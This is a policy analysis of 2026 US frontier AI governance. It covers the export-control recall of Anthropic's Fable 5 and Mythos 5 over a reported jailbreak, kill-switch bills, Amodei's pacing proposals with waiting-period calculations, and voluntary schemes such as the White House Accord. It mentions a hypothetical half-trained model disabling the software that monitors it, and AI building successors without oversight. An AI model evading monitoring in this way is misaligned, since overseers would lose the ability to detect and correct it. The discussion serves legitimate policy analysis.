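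A common scale would still fix a weakness in the other designs, which depend on vague words like "significant" and "adequate". If the levels were published, every developer would know in advance what a given test result requires. Assigning a level to a model would be harder than assigning one to nuclear material or a pathogen, where examiners can rely on physical properties such as the weight of plutonium in a building or the lethality of Ebola. A model's dangerous abilities can depend on how people prompt it and what tools they connect to it, so examiners would have to revise its level when these change, perhaps long after release.

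### The June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government has already forced a frontier model off the market without using any of these designs. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that it had received a Commerce Department letter with an export control directive. The directive required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* gives the main account of the episode.

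Export controls can apply inside the United States because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, wherever it happens. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans. It probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

According to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Jailbreaking a model means getting past its safeguards, usually with specially worded requests. Anthropic replied that the risks were no different from those of other models on the market. It disputed that "a narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. The Wall Street Journal reported that the directive followed concerns Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the White House. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic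 and also develops its own models.

Outsiders can't tell whether the government was right about the danger, because no procedure required it to publish its evidence, have an independent evaluator confirm the jailbreak, or compare Fable 5 with its competitors. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, called the decision "baffling", since the administration had loosened controls on advanced chips for China while it cut off close allies from models they were using to find security holes in their critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country "can be unplugged overnight" if it depends on others for technology.

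Under Anthropic's own proposal, published two days earlier, the agency would have needed a finding of significant risk from Anthropic's risk assessment or from the independent evaluator to act. A warning from another company's chief executive would not have counted as a violation. In the version with court enforcement, the agency could have acted immediately only against an imminent catastrophe, and a judge would then have reviewed the decision. Under OpenAI's design, CAISI could only have recommended a fix. Hassabis's proposal would have the labs work with the standards body on critical flaws discovered after release, but it includes no explicit power to recall a model.

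The directive did not end either line of models, and Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have since tried to give the government legal power to stop models. A House bill unveiled in July after the OpenAI hack would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. In September, Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

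The senators also discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). For the imaginary model, the secretary could ask why the company thinks a filter that fails one time in twenty is reasonable. This would put the burden of explanation on the company, which knows the model best. It would also give one cabinet member a great deal of influence, because "reasonable" has no settled meaning for a technology this new.

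The FRONTIER Act relies more on fines. It would set a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of duties such as incident reporting, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. Over a year, a single continuing violation could cost $365 million, or about 7% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion. That would be a significant expense for a company that size, but a leading developer might still pay a few weeks' fines to release a model before its rivals.

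### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies get the regulator that supervises them to serve their interests. In frontier AI, allegations of capture take two forms, which call for nearly opposite remedies.

Sacks and some smaller developers fear that the leading labs will use government power to keep rivals out. Sacks called Amodei's November legislative plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Pielemeier and colleagues note similar pushback from competitors and link to a post from the Canadian developer Cohere about who gets to define the rules for AI. Compliance costs could also keep smaller rivals out, even if nobody intends it. If evaluations and audits cost $50 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 1% of it on them, while one with $500 million would spend 10%.

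The proposals contain partial answers. Hassabis would exempt all non-frontier models and give open-source developers seats on the board, and OpenAI wants a framework that avoids "locking today's industry structure into law". But an exemption protects a small company only until it catches up, which is when an established lab would most want to stop it. In Hassabis's plan, established labs would also help develop the first tests that newcomers must pass. He wants the standards body to have its own tests eventually, but it should have them before passing becomes compulsory.

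Safety advocates have the opposite fear, that the regulator will be too lenient with the companies that fund it. In a letter to Senate leaders in September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups demanded that "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. The independent analyst Carmi Levy called Hassabis's plan a "self-serving roadmap", according to Kahn. On this count, the industry-funded body that Sacks prefers looks worse than a government agency.

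Government agencies can also come to rely on the companies they regulate. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification work to Boeing employees, partly because they had the expertise. An AI agency that can't hire enough specialists would be tempted to do the same. So public funding is only part of the remedy, and the agency also needs enough technical staff to check a company's work itself.

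### The fear of political favouritism

A government strong enough to resist the companies could also abuse its power over them. An administration might delay a critic's model for months and quickly approve a friend's. Just Security describes a "cloud of suspicion" that senior officials choose favourites for personal and political reasons. The June directive, which came without published evidence and applied to one company's models, did not ease that suspicion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the directive a significant escalation in the politicization of AI, but he also blamed Anthropic for inviting far-reaching controls.

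This is the best argument for OpenAI's design. An official who can only make recommendations can't use them to punish anyone, except by causing some embarrassment. A private standards body would put some distance between politicians and individual decisions, but the SEC would oversee it, and the president appoints the SEC's commissioners.

Anthropic's limits are the most direct reply, and they would work well against an official who wants to block a safe model. Because they narrow the agency's discretion and require it to enforce through the courts, that official would need a documented violation and a judge who agrees. The limits do less to prevent favouritism, because the agency "may" pursue remedies and so could decline to sue a friendly company whose model had failed its evaluation. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by letting state attorneys general who opt in enforce its penalties too,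 so a state such as California could still sue a developer on good terms with the White House.

The Commerce Department has already found a power to block releases in export law, so the danger of abuse would remain even if Congress refused to create one. A statute that required evidence and allowed court review would be safer, but it would protect developers only if Congress also limited the use of export controls against models sold in the United States. Otherwise, an administration that couldn't prove its case under the new law could go back to sending letters under export law.

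## Limits on the speed of AI development

A ban on releasing a model does not stop its developer from using it. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model involved and restricted its researchers' access (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI did this by choice, and a regulator with power only over releases could not have ordered it.

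Development could also become too fast for outside review. METR's team spent eleven weeks on its autumn assessment of Anthropic. At that pace, evaluators can still report on a current model if a company finishes a much better one every six months, but if automated research cuts the interval to two months, the company will be using the next model before the report on the last one appears. For these reasons, several of the 2026 proposals would limit development itself, an approach known as "pacing".

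### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and the estimated speedup falls from about 2 times to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier research.

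The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suspects in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic was simply late to a technique OpenAI already had. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI assistance for that jump, because coding agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025, so each company has sped up once.

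OpenAI added a different kind of evidence in November when it published its pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has never seen:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, and lower values are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4.

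OpenAI gave figures for 13 models, all tested on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

There is also a fairly ordinary explanation for the recent rapid progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released two years of accumulated human research in one model around March and ran it on computing power the company had been unable to use well. The earlier slow period also makes the recent progress look faster. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed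 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable through later stages of training.

Two indexes of capability show no such break in the trend. In a note of 5 December, METR offered the hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

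It is fairly clear that progress at Anthropic and OpenAI has sped up, but much less clear how much of this is due to AI. A regulator that waited for a definite answer might get it too late, because a self-reinforcing speed-up also shortens the time left to respond.

### Amodei's five principles

In September, Amodei called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. The November outline turns that call into five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes most of the wording, and *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes the rest.

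1. Risk assessment. A company would assess a new frontier model each time it begins to train the model or use it internally, and would cover alignment, monitoring and security. It would also publicly disclose serious incidents attributed to the model.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public".
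3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to give outsiders the kind of access that Anthropic now gives METR voluntarily.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. Pacing the frontier. Once a model reached certain capability thresholds, the government would block its training or deployment unless safety and security had improved to match.

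The power over training goes well beyond Anthropic's June framework, which mostly covers models that people outside the company can use. Under the November outline, the government could stop a training run if, for example, a half-trained model started disabling the software that monitors it. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process so that officials can't stop training arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so poor.

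Compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting regulation in addition to existing liability rules.

Amodei does not want a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He argues that a company can greatly reduce the risk through careful choices, and he wants more time for companies to make them.

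### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic has adopted a short version of the wait as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, although safety and security staff can use it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that this is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone.

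Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. It says no incident prompted the delay, and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. Staff found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in internal systems, using Anthropic's own models to find many of them. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

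Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay slows development. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Lifland's modelling suggests that such a delay, if other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The transfer of senior researchers may matter more, because a company can't quickly reverse it without people noticing.

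### How a waiting period would work

Suppose a company finishes training a much stronger model on 1 March. Under Anthropic's current rule, its researchers could start using the model to improve the next one on 15 March. A 60-day wait would end on 30 April, and a 90-day wait on 30 May. During the wait, the researchers would keep using the previous model for their research, and evaluators and security staff could study the new one.

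Three parts of this need careful drafting.

The start of the waiting period is hard to define because training has several stages and developers save usable copies of a model along the way. If the period starts only when training ends, researchers could use an unfinished copy before the wait begins. A law should therefore bar the use of these copies too. It also needs a test for "significantly greater capabilities", or a company could release a series of small upgrades internally, each too minor to trigger a wait.

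During the wait, someone has to check what staff use the model for. An engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug in the training code is doing capability research. A safety researcher who asks it for a better way to detect deception probably isn't, but the resulting method might also make training more efficient. Embedded evaluators could read the logs and settle such cases, which is one reason the third principle matters to the fourth.

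As Amodei describes it, the wait ends after a set number of days whether or not the model has passed a test, although the government could still block the model under the second principle. The length of the wait therefore also affects whether an assessment can be finished before it ends. METR's eleven-week assessment would have fitted into 90 days but not 60.

Amodei calls the wait "a control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt in one respect, which a simple model can show. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one does, each wait costs the company

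delay = length of wait × (1 − 1/*s*)

A 60-day wait sets the company back 12 days if the new model speeds up research by a quarter, because the company can do most of the same work with the old model in the meantime. The loss is 30 days if the new model doubles the speed of research, and 54 days if it makes research ten times as fast. So the rule has little effect on gradual progress and the most effect on sudden jumps, which are more dangerous.

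But the delay can never exceed the wait itself, so a 60-day wait could buy a full year only over seven or more generations of models. In September, Amodei had said that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, conclude that the November proposals would not buy that much. They and Lifland estimated the effects in more detail:

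| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | | | 126 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | |

Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability in general. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same forecasting model, built by Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project. Lifland also assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. These assumptions are generous, and real delays could well be shorter.

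### Limits based on measurements

A waiting period applies no matter how dangerous the new model is. The fifth principle would instead tie development to a model's capabilities, and OpenAI has proposed one way to measure them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Altman hopes the whole field will agree to such limits.

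Loss has advantages for this purpose. It falls smoothly as models improve, it doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do, and developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't measure what models learn through reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve alongside the criticism.

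That gap is large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. A company that reached the loss limit would therefore have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. It could also use the wait to develop better training methods, then make a sudden large advance when the limit rose.

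Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, and companies train on different data, so two models with the same loss may not be equally capable. Mowshowitz suggests starting with each company's progress against its own earlier models. That would work for publishing trends, but a law that set one number for all companies would need a common test text that each company kept out of its training data.

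Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge danger, and a cap would not depend on anyone agreeing how safe a model is. Like the compute thresholds in the state laws, the cap would become less effective as companies learned to do more research with each chip.

### Why a laboratory may not slow down alone

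On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Sceptics cited by Scientific American doubted that rivals would join, and one said "Elon Musk would never slow down". Others suspected a business motive, because Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing days before.

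The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July. More than 1,200 people at the leading companies had signed it by the next day, including Amodei, Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The letter said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to wanted only the option of slowing down later with a third party's support, not a pause.

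According to the letter, "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company from slowing down by itself. Axios compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. The table shows a version with two laboratories and invented scores, where higher is better for the laboratory. Each cell gives laboratory A's score first.

| What the laboratories do | No rule | A rule with a 2-point penalty for racing |
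|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A slows down, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| A races, B slows down | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Without a rule, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. With the penalty, each company does better by slowing down, whatever the other does.

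The penalty works only if the government detects violations often enough. If it catches a racing laboratory half the time, the expected penalty drops to 1 point, which cancels the gain from racing. If it catches violations less often than that, laboratories again have a reason to race. A large fine might therefore change very little without inspectors.

Real laboratories have somewhat more freedom to slow down than the table suggests. They make the choice repeatedly, their staff may leave a reckless employer, and a company that fears an accident enough may slow down even if others don't. Altman said that the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its training. Anthropic's six-week delay is another example, and Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both delays were still short, as one would expect from the table.

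Hassabis's July plan would have the industry's standards body coordinate a slowdown. He also backed Amodei's September call within hours, as did Altman, Nadella and Musk, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Musk's support suggests that the sceptics in June were too sure, though it doesn't prove that his company would keep to a slowdown.

A joint slowdown could violate American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. An agreement among five laboratories to delay their next models could look like a cartel even if their motive was safety. Having each company adopt the limits individually, as Pachocki suggests, would lower the risk but not remove it, because courts can infer an agreement from similar conduct and private discussions. A federal law that imposed the delay would largely solve the problem,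 since the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other. If Congress prefers a private body such as Hassabis's, it should state what the companies may agree on there.

A government that wants to impose limits also needs to know how much research AI is doing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticized SB 53's lack of checks, proposed in October that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Disclosure would not slow development, but consistent reports from every laboratory could show whether Anthropic's acceleration is unusual, which today's evidence can't show.

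### The objections

Slowing AI development could delay medical cures. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a disease kills 10,000 people a year, a 60-day delay in curing it would mean about 1,600 more deaths. The waiting period would do less harm than this suggests at first, because hospitals and biologists could keep using existing models and could start using a new one as soon as the company released it. A block on training would do more harm. Axios also reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI, so a slowdown that investors took seriously could financially hurt many people who have never used a chatbot.

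The second objection is that America would lose ground to China. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Gould and Bostock are right that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, the wait could use up a third to two thirds of that lead. Amodei answers that the lead is big enough for reasonable precautions, and that the United States can slow China by other means, such as tighter controls on chip exports. This answer seems right for a 60-day wait, but it would not justify a delay of several years.

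Critics on the other side consider the limits far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that only six more generations of Claude separate us from the dangerous level once self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

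Lifland welcomes waiting periods but would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with confidence. Amodei thinks an extra year or two might be enough to make the risk very small. No one can yet show who is right, so the most valuable part of the fourth principle may be letting an agency lengthen the wait. An agency could begin with 60 days and extend the period if safety research fell behind, but only if Congress gave it that power in advance.

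## Voluntary commitments compared with binding rules

A mandatory waiting period would need an act of Congress, and Congress has passed none of the frontier AI proposals. For now the federal government relies on the model reviews that President Trump ordered in June and the White House Accord of September, both of which are voluntary. Under both, companies do some of what the proposed laws would require, but they can stop without breaking any law.

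### The June executive order

The order is dated 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it three days later. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a review process. The NSA would lead classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and its director would use the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The agencies would also design a voluntary framework that lets developers do three things:

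- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it
- help choose those partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. For example, a developer might show a model to the government on 1 September and to selected banks and power companies on 1 October, then give those companies a few more weeks to find and patch their own weaknesses with it before releasing it publicly. This order makes sense for a model that is good at hacking. But a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered, because coverage depends on cyber capabilities alone.

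A rejected May draft allowed a longer review of up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the signed version as voluntary in form but notes that it "builds significant institutional architecture".

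### The unpublished testing framework

The framework was due on 1 August. A month earlier, officials were negotiating with companies over benchmarks, timelines and rules on who could use new models in the United States and abroad, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). On 4 August the administration presented the framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies agreed to it, but the administration does not plan to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

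The public therefore knows about the framework only through leaks. It reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. Developers are supposed to hand over models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, and the company's employees have limited access to them. That would briefly restrict internal use, which most release rules do not cover.

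Open-weight models appear to be left out, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials. This spares open-weight developers some work, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

The secrecy drew objections from opposite sides. The advocacy group ARI said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". The order rules out mandatory licensing, but Thierer has a point. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June with a letter, so a company invited to volunteer in August had good reason to accept.

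Companies do use the reviews. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October the government had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that the Commerce Department manages the process. The department's testing centre, CAISI, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Because the rulebook is unpublished, outsiders would struggle to tell whether political staff had influenced a review.

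### The White House Accord

The Accord covers more kinds of risk than the June order and relies on the companies to supervise themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of controls. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when they agreed on dates with the administration.

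| Layer | What the company promises | Deadline | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and stop them from getting into systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum is, and whether all six companies share it |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a training run or a release |
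| External auditor | Assess whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 | When the audit must finish, what the auditor may see and who reads the findings |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and see that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What follows if the committee finds that the company has broken the Accord |

Companies must hire auditors a month before the standards those auditors will check are due. Boards are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due. An auditor who started on 31 December and took eleven weeks, as METR did at Anthropic, would finish on 18 March, so the first board committees will probably meet without a finished audit.

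The wording also leaves companies room to miss the target date. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have the committee meet. A company whose committee met in March could still say it had kept the commitment, because it had aimed for January.

The Accord is broader than the state laws in one respect. Its promise to keep models from getting into other systems in unintended ways covers the July break-in at Hugging Face, which fell outside California's definition of a critical safety incident. Companies may be more willing to accept broad language when nobody can sue them over it.

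The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the Accord. In October its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They plan a system for labs to report hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems to the government. But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting, so it is unclear what they would do about such failures. The task force's 120-day period ends on 12 February 2027.

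In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute two weeks after the signing, Londoño (2026) discusses a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that the White House and some leading companies released. Like the Accord, it is voluntary and points towards self-regulation. It may be the Accord under another name or a companion to it. News reports on the Accord don't use the name and describe only one set of promises.

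### How companies kept earlier promises

Seven companies signed the first White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). Nine more joined over the following year. The eight commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what models can do. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force (White House, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, 2023).

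In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. They gave credit only for behaviour that a company had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

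The study mostly measures whether outsiders can confirm that companies kept their promises, and on average they could confirm only about half of them. A zero on this rubric doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it would score the same as one that leaves its weights unprotected. This matters for the Accord because its auditors could do thorough work without giving the public anything to check.

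The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check because one of them had a deadline. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Only 12 of the 20 had done so by late 2025.

The companies had also promised to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that point. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from each of the other frameworks would have reached 52%.

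Those criteria ask for more than the companies promised in Seoul, so a score of 35% does not measure how well they kept their promises. But Stelling and colleagues also found that companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development or to quantify the risk they would accept, and these gaps do concern what the companies had promised. They kept the easy part of the commitment, publishing a document, much better than the part that might one day have stopped them from building something.

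Vague promises also lead to disputes that nobody can settle. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before it published a safety report. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google said it was keeping them. No court or regulator had the authority to decide who was right.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made one of the most specific promises in the industry, which was to pause the training or release of more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place first. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026.

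Anthropic's main reason was that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It also argued that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting weights against the best state-backed hackers, without government help. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular risk reports.

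The reasoning is fairly persuasive, since a laboratory that stops while its rivals race gets the worst outcome in a prisoner's dilemma. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the laboratory at a disadvantage, and by 2026 that disadvantage had grown a great deal. It is hard to expect other laboratories to keep such a promise alone when Anthropic, which talks about catastrophic risk more than they do, would not.

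However, Anthropic later delayed its next model's pretraining, in November, although its framework no longer contained the old commitment. A company can behave better than it has promised to, but a government that relies on this is assuming that the same people, or people like them, will make the next decision.

### The case for voluntary schemes

Voluntary schemes are faster than legislation. The Accord's deadline for hiring auditors falls 93 days after the signing. Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, won't require an audit until 2028, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Speed is the strongest argument for the Accord, though the lack of a deadline for finishing the audits weakens it somewhat.

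Voluntary commitments are also easier to revise. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, told Curi that the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it. California's recent experience supports him. Its legislators wrote a definition of an incident in 2025 that did not cover the most prominent incident of 2026, and they will have to pass another bill to fix it. The six companies could fix a gap in the Accord at their next meeting, though they could just as easily remove a provision they found inconvenient.

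Another argument for voluntary commitments is that the people who know most about monitoring a model that is still being trained mostly work for the companies, and they may speak more openly to officials who can't fine them. This is plausible, but binding rules can protect candour too. The Federal Aviation Administration's rules are mandatory, yet American pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can avoid some of the penalties for breaking them. A frontier AI law could similarly reduce the fine for a company that promptly reports its own incident.

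Finally, voluntary schemes need no new statute. The administration set up model reviews with the agencies and powers it already had, while Congress was still discussing drafts. Londoño calls the Joint Commitment in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, but says it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Avoiding a statute is an advantage in itself for people who distrust regulators, but for everyone else the only advantage is that a voluntary scheme can start sooner, which matters less the longer Congress has had to act.

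### The case for binding rules

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for enforceable safety standards set by the government, and for independent evaluation of models before companies deploy them, including internally. They also wanted any federal law to set minimum requirements that states could add to. The signers included ARI, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, along with Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

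The signers pointed to the summer's incidents with AI agents and to whistleblowers' accounts. This evidence shows that the companies' own precautions failed, but not that binding rules would have worked. SB 53 was in force throughout the summer and did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. The letter is a stronger argument for standards with substantive requirements than for binding rules in general.

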